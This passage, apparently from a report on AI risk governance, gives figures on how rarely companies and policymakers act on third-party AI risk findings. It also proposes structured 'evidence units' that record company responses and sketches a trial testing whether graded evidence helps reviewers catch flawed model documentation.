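| Specific and proportionate action by the company | 179 that met the criteria for significant risk | 25 (14%) |
| Any use in policy | 211 | 40 (19%) |
| Binding action | 211 | 1 (0.5%) |

The figure for companies is probably too low, because a company counted only if it publicly documented a specific change, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a problem would look the same as one that ignored it. The study therefore shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company responded, which is a failure of oversight, but a different one from companies failing to act.

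An evidence unit could make that failure easier to see. Each adverse finding could have a field for the company's response, with a date and a link to the change, and anyone could see if the field was empty. Researchers could then count responses with a query instead of reading hundreds of reports. But this format couldn't replace a duty to respond, because it would help only if companies had a reason to fill in the field. The Belfer Center researchers looked at oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

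The Belfer study didn't compare graded findings with ungraded ones, so we don't know whether grades would make companies or officials more likely to act. A randomised trial could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers could give 200 policy officials and safety reviewers the same evidence about an invented model, presented to half of them as an ordinary system card and to the other half as graded evidence units. Both versions would contain the same planted flaws, such as a small token limit and a claim about the March version applied to the April one. The researchers would count how many people in each group noticed the flaws and how many approved a release they should have stopped.
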